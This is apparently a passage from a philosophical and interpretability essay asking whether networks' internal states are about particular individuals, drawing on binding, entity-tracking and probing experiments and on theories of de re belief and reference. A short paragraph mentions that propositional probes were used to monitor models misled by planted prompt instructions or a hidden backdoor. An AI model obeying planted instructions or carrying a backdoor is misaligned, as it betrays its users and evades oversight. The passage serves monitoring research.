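Keeping individuals apart involves only a small part of the model. Attention heads determine which earlier words the model takes information from. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough for an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the whole model and 0.34 for random sets of heads. When Oh and Demberg shifted the marker that some of these heads were searching for, the heads' main focus moved to the other pair in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random shift. When they also shifted the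 stored markers to match, the figure dropped to 12%. The result was less clear in the Llama models, where changing the stored markers had more effect than changing what the heads searched for.

The markers therefore persist when the contents change, as an index should, but the description "the first box introduced" also remains true of Box R after the swap. The contrast with people is more informative, because in the preview experiments their memory of a letter moved with its box. A language model of this kind cannot revise the activations at "rabbit" once it has computed them, so it has to use the activations at later words to record any change.

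In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), Tang, Zhao and colleagues examined stories with more changes, in which objects enter, leave and move between seven boxes. They trained probes on the activations at the last word of the question. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for whether an object from the story was in the box asked about were right about 90% of the time, with chance at 50%. Probes for where each object was, regardless of the box asked about, were right less than 30% of the time, with chance at about 12%. The researchers found no sign that the model works through the changes one by one, either as it reads or from layer to layer. It seems to gather information from the relevant sentences all at once when it reaches the question.

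It is doubtful that this counts as tracking. The model preserves enough information to work out where the rabbit is, but the probes found no record that is continuously updated as the rabbit moves. Correct answers are not enough to show that a model tracks entities. According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), accuracy on ordinary narratives falls as the situation becomes more complex, both in people and in models, but quite different mechanisms could produce that similarity.

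### Two pills in two boxes

Tang and colleagues found that when an object is removed from a box in a story, the model marks the object with a sort of "removed" tag. Probes could find the tag both at the word for the object and at the number of the box. When the researchers erased it at the object's word, the model began to name the removed object again. Erasing it at the box number had no such effect. The activations at the box number thus carried information about which box had lost its object, but the model did not use it.

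This causes no errors in the usual tests, because no two boxes contain the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote stories with one pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, along with a jar. The pill is then removed from Box 0, and the model has to list what is in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B left out the remaining pill in 56% of cases, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 27%. Erasing the tag at "pill" made the models list the missing pill in roughly three quarters of these failures.

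In the failures, the tag applied to pills in general, not specifically to the pill in Box 0. It is like the signals for a kind, which apply to both cars when two are in view. In these cases, it would be wrong to report that the model "represents, of the pill in Box 0, that it is gone", even though the model answers questions about Box 0 correctly. The larger model distinguished the pills most of the time, so something else must have helped it, possibly a weaker signal tied to the box.

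### A man and another man

All of these tasks provide labels. Alice has a name, Box R has a letter, and even the two pills are in numbered boxes. The evidence so far is therefore for markers that exist alongside a label, whereas the frame-predicting network had no word for either car. The language models also do not obviously lack the relevant concepts, since they can use "box" and "pill" in many other sentences.

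In one of Feng and Steinhardt's variants, each person had a name, a country and a hobby, as in "Carol from Italy likes arts." In some versions, both people had the same name, so the model had to distinguish, say, a Carol from Italy and a Carol from Japan. Exchanging one set of markers still reversed the answers, reducing accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00. Exchanging both sets returned it to 1.00. The markers therefore do not depend on the people having different names, but the model could still have used their countries to tell them apart.

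Zhu and Frank (2024), in *LIEDER*, tested whether language models keep apart individuals that have no name. After "John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too", it is odd to continue with "The dog is very cute", because there are two dogs. The continuation is fine if only one of the men owns a dog, so a model that keeps the dogs apart should give it a lower probability when both do. Seven models, including several from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, almost always gave it a lower probability when neither man owned a dog than when one did. They did so clearly less often when both men owned one.

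The models might not have learned that "the dog" requires exactly one dog, or they might have missed that the second "a dog" introduces a new animal. Zhu and Frank favour the second explanation, because the difficulty depended on whether the text made it explicit that the dogs were distinct. If they are right, these models sometimes had only one discourse referent where there should have been two, so a search for two markers would fail. However, the experiment measured only probabilities, and newer models may do better. The dogs also have different descriptions, since one is John's and the other is Mark's.

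A stricter test would combine such sentences with the exchange of markers. For example, a man sits at the bar and another man sits by the window. They change places, and then the man at the bar orders tea and the man by the window orders coffee. The model is asked what the man who was first at the bar ordered, and the correct answer is coffee. The researcher would estimate the difference between the two markers from other stories about unnamed people, then exchange the markers at the two mentions of "man" in the opening sentence. If the model then answered "tea", and a random change of the same size made no difference, the model would be using a marker that does not depend on a name. To test whether that marker represented more than "the first man introduced", the researcher could replace both markers with artificial ones, as Feng and Steinhardt did for named people, and check whether the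 model still followed each man to his new seat.

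## What connects an internal state to one object in the world

The experiment would work even though the two men at the bar do not exist. But a de re report requires a real object. If a researcher reports that a network expects, of car A, that it will turn off, car A must exist, and something must connect the network's signal to car A rather than to its twin.

Within one clip, the researcher can see which car the signal goes with. But suppose that a film crew shoots the scene on a real road on two different days. On Monday it uses cars A and B, and on Tuesday it uses C and D, which are the same make and colour. By a freak accident, every frame comes out the same to the last pixel. The network's weights have not changed, so its activations are the same numbers on both days. It still seems right to say that the signal was about A on Monday and about C on Tuesday. If so, the activations do not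 settle which car the signal is about. (The earlier clips came from a simulator, where the nearest thing to a car is an entry in the program's memory. Filmed cars avoid the question of whether such an entry counts as the object.)

Schellenberg (2016), in *Perceptual Particularity*, describes a similar case in a person. Kim sees a cup. Without her noticing, someone replaces it with another cup exactly like it, and after that she hallucinates a cup. It seems to her that she has seen one cup throughout. Schellenberg argues that the cup is part of what makes Kim's perceptual state the state it is, so a different cup means a different state. Some philosophers hold instead that Kim is in the same state each time and only her surroundings differ. Schellenberg also points out that an experience, such as a hallucination, can seem to present one particular thing when no such thing exists. Likewise,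 swapping tests can show that a signal works as a marker for a single car, but not which actual car, if any, it marks.

Philosophers have several accounts of what the tie consists in. They developed them for people, so applying them to a network takes some extrapolation.

### Kaplan's three conditions

Sally had only a description that happened to fit Bill. In the same way, Ralph can work out at his desk that the shortest spy is a spy (assuming that no two spies are the same height), and he still has nothing to tell the police. To exclude such cases, the American philosopher David Kaplan, in *Quantifying In* (1968), set three conditions on the representation α that someone uses to think about a thing x:

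- Denotation: α picks out x.
- Origin: x played a part in how the person came to have α. Kaplan compares this with what makes a picture a picture *of* someone. A photograph of one twin is not a photograph of the other, however well it fits her.
- Vividness: α has a substantial role in the person's picture of the world, rather like a main character in a story.

A's flashing indicator set off the signal on Monday and C's set it off on Tuesday, so the two signals differ in origin. Denotation is harder to apply, because a signal that encodes "grey car, in front" fits thousands of cars and picks out A only on this stretch of road at this moment. Vividness depends on what happens inside the network, so a researcher can study it with activations alone, for instance by deleting the signal and counting how many predictions change. But Kaplan set no threshold for vividness, and A plays a rather small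 part in what the network represents if the network stores only A's position and speed.

Two cars can also meet one condition each. If the signal jumps to B behind the lorry, it still comes from A but now encodes B's position. No car meets both conditions, so on Kaplan's account the network has no de re state about either, at least until B has supplied enough of what the signal encodes to count as its origin too.

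### Being in contact, and knowing which

Tyler Burge's *Belief De Re* (1977) sets a weaker requirement. In a de re belief, the believer stands in a relation to the object that depends on context and is not fully captured by the believer's concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* contrasts "the shortest spy in all the world in 2019", which is entirely conceptual, with "that red sphere", which depends on which sphere is there. Burge argued that anyone with de dicto, or fully conceptual, beliefs must also have de re beliefs, but not the reverse. This leaves room for a creature, or perhaps a network, that is related to particular objects in this way but has no de dicto beliefs. Light from A reached the camera on Monday and light from C on Tuesday, and that difference can affect which object the network's state is about even if the network does not represent the difference.

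Burge later added conditions that a bare index would not meet. He holds that perception always presents a thing *as* being some way, and that it picks the thing out only if something it attributes to the thing is true. At minimum, it must be true that the thing is a whole, trackable body. The network can therefore pick out a van even if it treats the van as a car, but it picks out nothing if its signal responds to a patch of glare.

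Gareth Evans set a much stricter condition in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), where he held that nobody can think about a thing without knowing which thing it is. A person can know this by seeing the thing now, by being able to recognise it, or by knowing something true of it alone. Evans imagines a man who once saw two indistinguishable steel balls hanging from the same point and circling around it. The man now believes nothing about one ball that he does not believe about the other, and it seems wrong to say he can think about just one of them.

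The two cars are in much the same position, except that the network has a signal attached to one of them. While A is in view, the signal can single it out by its place. Once A is hidden behind the lorry, the signal can still single it out only if the network keeps estimating A's position or retains the information that A flashed, because the network could not recognise A afterwards. If it does neither, and the signal simply attaches to whichever car comes out first, the network cannot distinguish A from the other car, even if the first car happens to be A. Evans also required thoughts to meet the generality constraint, so he would probably have denied that the frame-predicting network has thoughts. But he allowed that a state can carry information from one particular thing without being a thought, as a photograph does, and the signal might be such a state.

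### Lewis's formula

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), David Lewis gave an account that fits into one sentence:

S believes of x that it is F if S bears some relation of acquaintance R to x and to nothing else, and S takes the one thing to which it bears R to be F.

Ralph, for example, bears one such relation to the man he glimpsed in a brown hat and another to the man he saw at the beach, which is how he can believe opposite things of the same man. Not every relation counts. Acquaintance, for Lewis, requires that S's states depend causally on the thing in a way that can pass on reliable information about it, as they do when S sees someone or gets letters from them. Ralph has no such relation to the shortest spy. (Lewis also allowed a description that captures a thing's essence, but the network is unlikely to have one for a car.)

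For the network, let x be car A and let F be "will turn off". R is the relation the network bears to a car when this signal gets its information from that car. On Monday the network bears R only to A, and the predicted frames show A turning off. On Tuesday the network bears R only to C.

The formula is most useful when the signal jumps to B. The car the signal started with and the car it now gets its information from are picked out by different relations, but both were A until the lorry got in the way. Afterwards, the first is still A and the second is B. The network predicts that the car now carrying the signal will turn off, so by the formula it expects B to turn off. It expects the same of A only if it still uses the fact that the signal started there. If it makes the same predictions for A as for any car that never flashed, it doesn't expect A to turn off. The jump then looks like an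 ordinary false expectation about B, whereas someone who uses the signal's origin to decide which car it represents would call it a confusion about which car is A.

The last part of the formula is hard to apply to the frame-predicting network. Lewis analysed all belief as ascribing a property to oneself, in this case the property of bearing R to something that will turn off, and nothing suggests that the network represents itself. Recanati (2009), in *Singular Thought*, makes a related objection about people. A speaker can refer to Aristotle because a chain of speakers leads back to him, even if the speaker has never thought about such chains. Lewis was willing to say that people do think of Aristotle as the one they have heard of under that name. That may be true of people, but it is hard to believe that a pixel predictor does anything equivalent. A weaker condition would require only that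 the network *use* what reaches it through R to predict what the thing at the other end will do, which interventions can test. But the network would then stand in the relation without representing it, which is what Recanati proposes instead of Lewis's account.

### Files, and where their contents come from

Recanati builds on the philosopher Kent Bach's distinction between two ways a thought can get its object. The object is either whatever fits a description or whatever stands in the right relation to the thought. In an example by Keith Donnellan, someone at a party sees a person with a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The glass contains water, but the question is still about that man because the speaker can see him.

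Recanati thinks of such relations as the basis of *mental files*. A mental file stores what a person learns about a thing through contact with it, and it is about the thing the information comes from, even if much of the information is false. A file for something in view lasts only as long as the contact does. Others, such as a person's file on Mont Blanc, collect information from any source and last for years. The network's signal resembles a temporary file, and Recanati sees a connection with the object files of psychology.

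After a jump from car A to the wrong car, B, such a file contains information from both. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, describes Evans's proposal about names, which would also apply here. Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it, so its reference can change over time. By that rule, the signal would be about A at first, then about neither car clearly, and eventually about B. A researcher could estimate each car's share of the information by altering the frames that show A, then those that show B, and measuring how much the signal changes each time.

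Recanati also allows a file to be opened before contact. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier named Neptune when he knew only that some planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. Recanati argues that a file's purpose is to store information gained through contact, so one may open it in the expectation of contact. If contact follows, the earlier thoughts were already about the planet; if it never does, the file has no referent. Similarly, the network might start a signal when headlights sweep across a wall, before the car comes round the bend. Stricter philosophers would say that the signal is not about the car until the car appears. But contact comes in degrees. Recanati borrows the case of someone who sees huge footprints in the sand and says, "He must be a giant." The remark seems more clearly about a particular man if the speaker is looking at a toe sticking out of the sand. Headlights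 on a wall are somewhere between the footprints and the toe.

### Doing without the link, or without the object

*Latitudinarians* think no special link is necessary. For them, de re belief is a special case of de dicto belief, and Ralph does believe of the shortest spy that he is a spy. Kaplan himself later decided that a person can coin a name for something known only by description and thereby think about it directly. His example was "Newman 1", a name for the first child born in the next century, though he added that people seldom have reason to coin such names.

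John Hawthorne and David Manley also reject the need for a link, partly because people make de re reports so freely. Recanati tests their view on a case in which someone called John believes that every six-year-old can learn to play tennis in ten lessons. John has never heard of Ann, who is six. Someone tells her, "John believes that you can learn to play tennis in ten lessons", and in a sense this is true. Recanati recalls Hawthorne publicly accepting that John therefore has a thought about Ann in particular. Recanati thinks this erases the distinction that the theory was supposed to explain, and he concludes that philosophers should not start from reports.

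The warning applies to interpretability. If a network has only processed clips of a junction where every car turns off, one can say that it expects car A to turn off, in the same sense that John has a belief about Ann. The attribution would be true even if no signal in the network tracked any individual car.

Crane (2011), in *The Singularity of Singular Thought*, agrees that reports are the wrong place to start, but he also drops the requirement that the object exist. After his success with Neptune, Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. Vulcan does not exist, yet Le Verrier's thoughts about it were directed at one particular object, just as his thoughts about Neptune were. Crane therefore distinguishes *reference*, which is a relation to something that exists, from *aboutness*, which does not require the object to exist.

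According to Crane, a thought is about one particular thing because of how the thinker treats new information. If you have met the twins Ryan and Brian and taken them for one person, your single mental file splits into two when you discover your mistake. Your general idea of a twin does not split when you learn that Ryan and Brian are twins. One could run a similar test on the network. A grey car drives past, and a little later another one does, so that it could be the same car going round the block. Then both appear side by side. A signal for one individual should split into two, each with part of the earlier record, whereas a signal for the kind "car" would be active for both cars without splitting. Crane concedes Jody Azzouni's objection that the criterion does not yet distinguish a file for one thing from a file for a group.

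### Where the verdicts on the network differ

The table shows which car, if any, the network's state is about under each account in four situations. In the third, both cars are behind the lorry and the network has lost track of them. It has only the rule that the first car to come out will turn off. That car will be A. In the fourth, the road is empty, but a camera fault has produced the same pixels as on Monday.

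| Account | The signal stays on A | The signal jumps to B | There is only a rule | The road was empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan (1968) | A, if the signal is vivid enough | Neither, at least at first | None | None |
| Burge | A | B, once B is in view | None | None |
| Evans | A, if the network can tell which car it is | Probably neither | None | None |
| Lewis | A | B, and A only if the network still uses the signal's origin | None | None |
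| Recanati | A | A at first, then B as its information takes over | None | None, though there is a file |
| Latitudinarians | A | Whichever car fits the description | A | None |
| Crane | A | One car, but his criterion does not settle which | None | A car that does not exist |

When the signal stays on A, the accounts differ only over how much the network has to do to represent A. When the signal jumps to B, they also disagree about which object it represents, because some go by where the signal started and others by where it now gets its information. A researcher who writes that the signal "represents A" after a jump has therefore sided with the first group, perhaps without noticing. It would be safer to write that the signal began with A and now carries information from B.

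In practice, this rule needs the most caution. The predicted frames might look the same as they would if the network had tracked A, so anyone who judges by the output alone will adopt the latitudinarian standard by default. In the empty-road case, the disagreement is partly over the word "about". Crane admits that one could reserve it for things that exist, if one has another way to describe what Le Verrier was doing.

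### Individuals who exist only in the text

The problem of the empty road comes up constantly with language models. The linguist Lauri Karttunen introduced the term *discourse referent* in the 1970s for cases like this one. A speaker can say "It is black" after "Bill has a car", but it makes no sense after "Bill doesn't have a car", because only the first sentence gives later ones something to refer back to. Irene Heim compared a listener to a clerk with a set of file cards. The clerk starts a new card for "a car" and adds information to an old one for "it" or "the car". In Heim's theory, the text is true if actual things match all the cards. A card is therefore not yet tied to anything in particular. The card for "a man at the bar" matches any man who does what the text describes.

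Most binding experiments use invented people. When Feng and Steinhardt's model links Alice to France, there is no Alice to take the place of x in Lewis's formula, so any de re report that requires an actual Alice is false. On Crane's view, the model's marker could still be about Alice, just as Le Verrier's thoughts were about Vulcan. An interpreter who wants an actual object can instead choose the particular occurrence of the word "Alice" in the prompt that is causally connected to the marker, but a report about that word is much less interesting than one about a person.

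### Peano, Luke and the ants

If the text mentions Giuseppe Peano, there was a real man for the model's word to refer to. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) examines whether it does refer to him. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine that ants at a picnic happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, while a friend, Luke, sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants have not said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

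Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it contains the same mistake. If the name in his message referred to whoever fits his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true. It refers to Peano instead because Luke got the name from people whose use of it traces back to Peano. Similarly, someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by calling an elm a beech. A language model has had no contact with Peano either, but its training text also comes from people whose use of the name traces back to him, so lack of contact alone cannot show that the model's words fail to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the way this kind of reference requires.

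Koch argues that a language model can use a name to refer to a particular thing without having intentions, which he assumes it lacks. On Saul Kripke's account of names, someone first gives a thing its name, and the name then passes along a chain of speakers. Each new speaker must intend to use it for the same thing as the person it came from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives his name to a pet aardvark breaks the chain. Koch argues that the intention ensures that later uses match earlier ones, and that training does the same by building the model to use words as its training text does. This holds only because of how engineers actually train models, since they could train one to deviate from human usage.

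Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply that the argument covers few words. They say it is unclear what "democracy" would lead back to, and that "here" needs a speaker with a location. They also argue that people refer by using words, and that the words themselves don't refer. In their view, the difference between Luke's message and the ants' trail lies in what the reader thinks produced each one. Yet they want the public to be able to check a model's statements, and they grant that readers want to take "electron" in a model's summary of physics papers as referring to electrons.

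Wheeler raises a different objection in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*. He argues that training does not pass on reference, because it treats text only as evidence about which words follow which. Counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books does not make someone a participant in the philosophers' discussions. Wheeler relies partly on ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, which are weak evidence, though nobody disputes that models learn by predicting the next word. The comparison with counting is less convincing, since the binding experiments show that models also link names to what a text says about their bearers. Wheeler does not conclude that the output is meaningless, because he thinks the designers' intentions make models' sentences true or false, much as a thermostat can display a true temperature because its designers built it to.

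The dispute about names is mainly over why a model's word refers, though Baggio and Murphy deny that any word refers by itself. Koch's explanation requires the least, but it depends on the name having a history.

### New names for new things

Some names have no history of use. In *Are language models more like libraries or like librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) start from the idea that a model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written. They defend this idea for many new sentences, whose meaning can derive from human text. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Lederman and Mahowald think sentences can get their meaning this way even if models do not belong to our speech communities, because the models are causally sensitive to whether their data are intelligible.

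The idea is hard to apply when a model gives a new name to a new thing. Suppose a user describes two stray cats, and the model calls the larger one Biscuit and keeps using the name. No earlier use of "Biscuit" leads back to this cat. Lederman and Mahowald point out that the case would be easy to explain if the model had beliefs, desires and intentions. On one theory, *interpretationism*, a system has such attitudes, whether or not it is conscious, if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well.

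Koch allows a less demanding explanation, in which a model could introduce a name by giving a description, such as "the larger of the two cats". The user's contact with the cats would then connect the name to the larger one, particularly once the user adopts the name. But this explains only why the *word* refers. Philosophers disagree about whether naming something by description lets even a person think about that particular thing, as the case of Newman 1 showed.

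### What the word refers to and what the state is about

Whether the words a system produces refer to an object is a separate question from whether any of its internal states is about that object. A photocopier can reproduce a page about Peano, and the name on the copy refers to him, although nothing in the machine is about him. The frame-predicting network may have a state that is about car A, even though it has no words. Neither Mandelkern and Linzen nor Koch tries to show that the model itself refers to anything.

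A name and the record a model stores with it can even refer to different people. Suppose that most of a model's training text mistakenly describes Gödel's life and work under the name "Peano". Kripke's account suggests that the name still refers to Peano, because its history begins with him. But the information the model stores with the name comes mostly from Gödel. If a record is about the dominant source of its information, then this record is about Gödel. A researcher who found it and wrote "the model represents Peano as a logician from Vienna" would be assuming that the name and the record refer to the same man.

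Internal states can still help settle what a word refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen mention that in BERT, an older language model, the activations for an ambiguous word fall into separate clusters, one for each sense. These clusters could show whether "kiwi" in a given sentence means the fruit or the bird. Researchers could look for similar clusters for two people with the same name. Such a cluster would show which information the model is using, but researchers would have to trace that information back through the training text to find out whom it is about.

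### The same activations in different surroundings

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that its rivers and taps contain a different liquid, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. When people there say "water", they refer to XYZ, even if nobody on either planet knows any chemistry yet. Suppose a company on each planet trains a language model in exactly the same way, on texts that match letter for letter. The two models have the same weights and, given the same prompt, the same activations. If the models' words inherit their reference from the training texts, "water" refers to a different liquid in each model's outputs.

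Burge extended this reasoning from words to thoughts. He argued that a person's thoughts depend partly on their physical and social surroundings, so two people with the same inner make-up can think different things. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers now deny this.

In his 2025 paper on propositional interpretability, Chalmers concludes that if the content of a state depends on its surroundings, an interpreter cannot fully determine that content from activations and weights alone, whatever the method. One remedy is to give the interpreter information about the surroundings as well. For the film of the two cars, this could simply be a note of which cars drove on which day. For a language model, it would include where the training text came from, which is much harder to establish.

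The other remedy is to study only *narrow content*, the part of a state's content that internal duplicates share. On both Monday and Tuesday, the network treats the car its signal comes from as about to turn off, and a researcher can establish this without knowing who was driving which car. But a description of narrow content leaves out whether the car was A or C, which a de re report must specify.

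## From following a thing to perceiving it or believing something about it

Suppose the signal passes every test, and the light that reached the camera came from car A, so nobody disputes which car the signal is about. The researcher can then report that the network is following A. "The network sees A" and "the network believes that A will turn off" are stronger reports, because in making them the researcher attributes a perception or a belief to the network. If they are read de re, "car A" is the researcher's own phrase, so the network needs no concept of cars. But the network must still see A for the first report to be true, and believe something about A for the second.

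### Seeing a car and reacting to its light

A single cell that swims towards a lamp responds to something outside itself, but few people would say that it sees the lamp. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge calls states like the cell's *sensory registration*: they depend reliably on a stimulus and have the function of doing so. A biologist can explain what the cell does by the light at its surface, without mentioning the lamp. For Burge, perception begins when a system separates what is due to the object from what is due to the conditions under which it senses the object. Psychologists call such abilities *perceptual constancies*.

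Size is a simple example. In a basic camera, a thing of height H at distance d has an image of height

h = fH/d

where f depends only on the camera. A box 1.5 metres tall at 30 metres and a box 3 metres tall at 60 metres therefore have images of the same height. A state that varies with h registers the image. A state that varies with H, whatever the distance, represents the size of the box.

A researcher could look for such a state in the video network by varying size and distance separately. Plain boxes would be better than vehicles, because a network might have learned how big lorries usually are. The researcher would then alter the state and check whether this changes a prediction that depends on real size, such as whether the box will fit under a bridge further down the road.

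The marks of tracking do not test for perceptual constancies. The repainting test changes the car's actual colour, whereas colour constancy means treating a car as the same colour when the light changes. A network could follow a patch across the picture without estimating the size or distance of anything, or estimate the size of every box in every frame without tracking any of them. The experiments on position codes in vision-language models are not much help in testing for constancies either, because in a picture of flat shapes there is little difference between a place in the picture and a place in the scene.

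Constancies also seem insufficient for perception. A phone camera that corrects for yellow lamplight has something like colour constancy, but it does not see. Burge holds that perception belongs to a whole individual rather than to one of its parts, which gives him a reason to exclude the camera. This requirement might also exclude the frame-predicting network, which has no body and no needs that its states could serve. If the network passed the test with the boxes, there would be good evidence that it represents how tall the box is, but whether it sees the box would still depend on what counts as an individual.

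John Campbell, in *Reference and Consciousness* (2002), adds a requirement that concerns thought, arguing that conscious attention gives people their knowledge of what "that" refers to. If someone in a crowded room tells you that "that woman" is a doctor, Campbell holds that you do not know whom they mean until you have picked her out in conscious experience. Some people with brain damage have *blindsight*, the ability to guess correctly about things in a part of the visual field where they report no experience. Such a person might point at the woman and still not know which woman the speaker meant.

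Campbell does not require the person to know what kind of thing the object is. For him, the network's lack of a concept of cars would not be an obstacle, but a lack of experience would be, and wording the attribution de re would not remove that obstacle. A defender of the network can reply that people with blindsight lack more than experience, since they rarely use what they detect unless someone prompts them to guess. If that is why they don't know which woman the speaker means, researchers could test a network for the missing ability by checking how freely it uses the signal. If they don't know because they lack experience, there is no agreed way to test whether a network has what they lack.

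### Four conditions on "this one is in front"

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as conditions for a language model's internal state to count as a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. They are looking for a state that marks a claim as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses to work out what to write. They had sentences such as "Paris is in France" in mind. A state of the form "this one is F" needs a marker for the individual, a state for the attribute F, and something that makes the network treat the individual as having F.

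*Accuracy* requires that what the researcher decodes is mostly true when one would expect the model to be right. For the cars, the researcher would compare the decoded claim "this one is in front" with the simulator's record. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but truth is easier to check and better explains why a model succeeds. If A brakes behind the lorry and B comes out where A should be, a network that takes B for A makes a reasonable mistake that still lowers its accuracy.

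A probe's accuracy can mislead, because other properties often go together with truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that accurately distinguished true statements from false ones. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes were evidently detecting a property that went with truth only in the original sentences.

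*Coherence* requires the decoded claims to fit together. If this car is in front, it is not behind, and the other car is not in front. Equivalent descriptions should give the same result, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" should agree with "the dog is to the left of the cup". The method must also work for combinations, such as "this one is in front and slowing down". This last requirement brings back part of what the de re form removed. The network still needs no concept of cars, but its states for "in front" and "slowing down" have to combine freely enough to occur together.

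Chalmers describes a failure of this sort. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model told people to fly to Rome if they wanted to see the tower, but when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit had changed how the model responded to the tower's name more than what it represented as being in Rome, so it would be too generous to say that the model believes, of the Eiffel Tower, that it is in Rome.

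A network with two cameras might represent car A as in front in one state and as behind in another, much as Ralph has conflicting beliefs about Ortcutt. A researcher who reports the network's beliefs de re should therefore test whether they are coherent within one way of representing the car. Otherwise the network's failure to recognise that both states are about the same car would look like a failure to have beliefs at all.

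*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across different subjects. Ideally, a single direction in the activations would represent truth for every claim. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against this in current models, where the direction seems to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. They accept that the condition is partly practical, because an interpreter could make little use of truth represented in scattered ways. For the cars, a probe trained on "this one is in front" should still work when the signal is on B, or on a bicycle. The same method should also decode "this one is wet".

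*Use* requires the state to influence the output as a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If a researcher shifts the model's state for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should recommend something worse. They find this kind of use harder to test than use of a grammatical property, because a belief can lead to almost any action, depending on what the believer wants. It is easier to test in the frame-predicting network, but only because the network can do nothing except draw A turning off, whereas someone at the roadside who believes that A will turn off can step back, wave to the driver or bet on it.

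Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must also be stable over time. A belief about a tracked individual seems to require some stability. If the network loses "this one flashed" whenever the car disappears, it has no belief left about that car. No experiment described so far applies all four conditions to a state about one unlabelled thing.

### Reading whole facts from the activations

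Researchers have got further with individuals that have names. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt tried to read facts such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy) from the activations of a model that had just processed a text. Chalmers describes how the method works:

1. A name probe finds the people in the text, such as Greg.
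2. A country probe finds the countries, such as Italy.
3. A binding probe checks which name goes with which country. It uses the fact that words the model has bound together share their values in one small part of the activations, the *binding subspace*.
4. The method combines each matching pair into a proposition.

Earlier probes for facts needed separate training for every proposition. Twenty names and twenty countries give 400 possible facts about who lives where, but this method needs only the name, country and binding probes.

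Feng, Russell and Steinhardt trained their probes on simple English templates, and the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They then examined cases in which the model answered wrongly because of instructions planted in the prompt, a hidden backdoor or a gender stereotype. The decoded facts still tended to match the text. But they did not determine the model's answers in those cases, and use is what separates a belief from a mere trace. Someone who claims that the model believed one thing and said another has to show that the decoded facts guide the model elsewhere.

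As Chalmers describes the method, its probes detect Greg, Italy and a link between them, but not what the relation is. The researcher labels the link "LivesIn" because the texts contain no other relation between people and countries. The same link might be present if Greg had only flown over Italy, just as Dai and colleagues' direction for order hardly depended on whether the objects were in the boxes.

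Later work on binding suggests other ways such a probe could fail. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the markers fade in long texts, so a probe that relies on matching them could miss facts that the model can still output. The failures with two pills in two boxes show a different problem. A "removed" tag that applies to pills in general cannot support a proposition about one particular pill.

The approach could also work for things without names. In the video network, the tracking signal could replace the name probe, and the result would be TurnsOff(that one). Chalmers points out, however, that such probes need a prepared list of things to look for, and that researchers must know the facts to train them. The probes also do not identify the model's attitude to what it represents. A model could bind Greg to Italy after reading that Greg lives there, after reading that Ann thinks he does,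 or after being asked to suppose that he does.

### Having a representation and acting on it

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, separate the question of representation from that of action. They review the main philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet the conditions of each. In these models, training has selected for internal states that carry information about the world, affect the output, support reasoning and mirror the structure of what they represent. Part of the evidence comes from a network trained on the board game Othello. Much of the argument would also apply to the signal for car A if that signal passed the tests of information and intervention.

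Most theories of belief also require a disposition to act. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines believing a claim as being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the claim were true. On such a theory, belief and desire require each other. The frame-predicting network doesn't meet this requirement unless drawing the next frame counts as an action that it wants to perform well. If engineers connected the network to a car's brakes, so that the signal on A affected when that car slowed down, the larger system would be a much better candidate for having beliefs.

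Goldstein and Levinstein reply that producing text is a rich enough form of action for a language model, since a person who could only type could still have beliefs and desires. They cite games in which a model's offers changed after it had played the other role. They also consider coding agents, which divide a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. But the user sets an agent's goals, and the agents they describe start each session without memories. Different stages of training may also have given an agent a mix of tendencies rather than a single set of desires. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore leave open whether language models have beliefs.

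On Stalnaker's definition, the de re form does not make it easier to tell whether a model has beliefs, because the definition requires desires whether one describes the object in the model's terms or the researcher's. The de re form helps somewhat more on theories that identify beliefs with internal states. Researchers then need to find a state that is about A and plays the role of a belief, but that state need not mean "car". Goldstein and Levinstein also think these theories are easier to apply to models, because researchers have complete access to what happens inside them.

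### Reasons for saying that models have no beliefs

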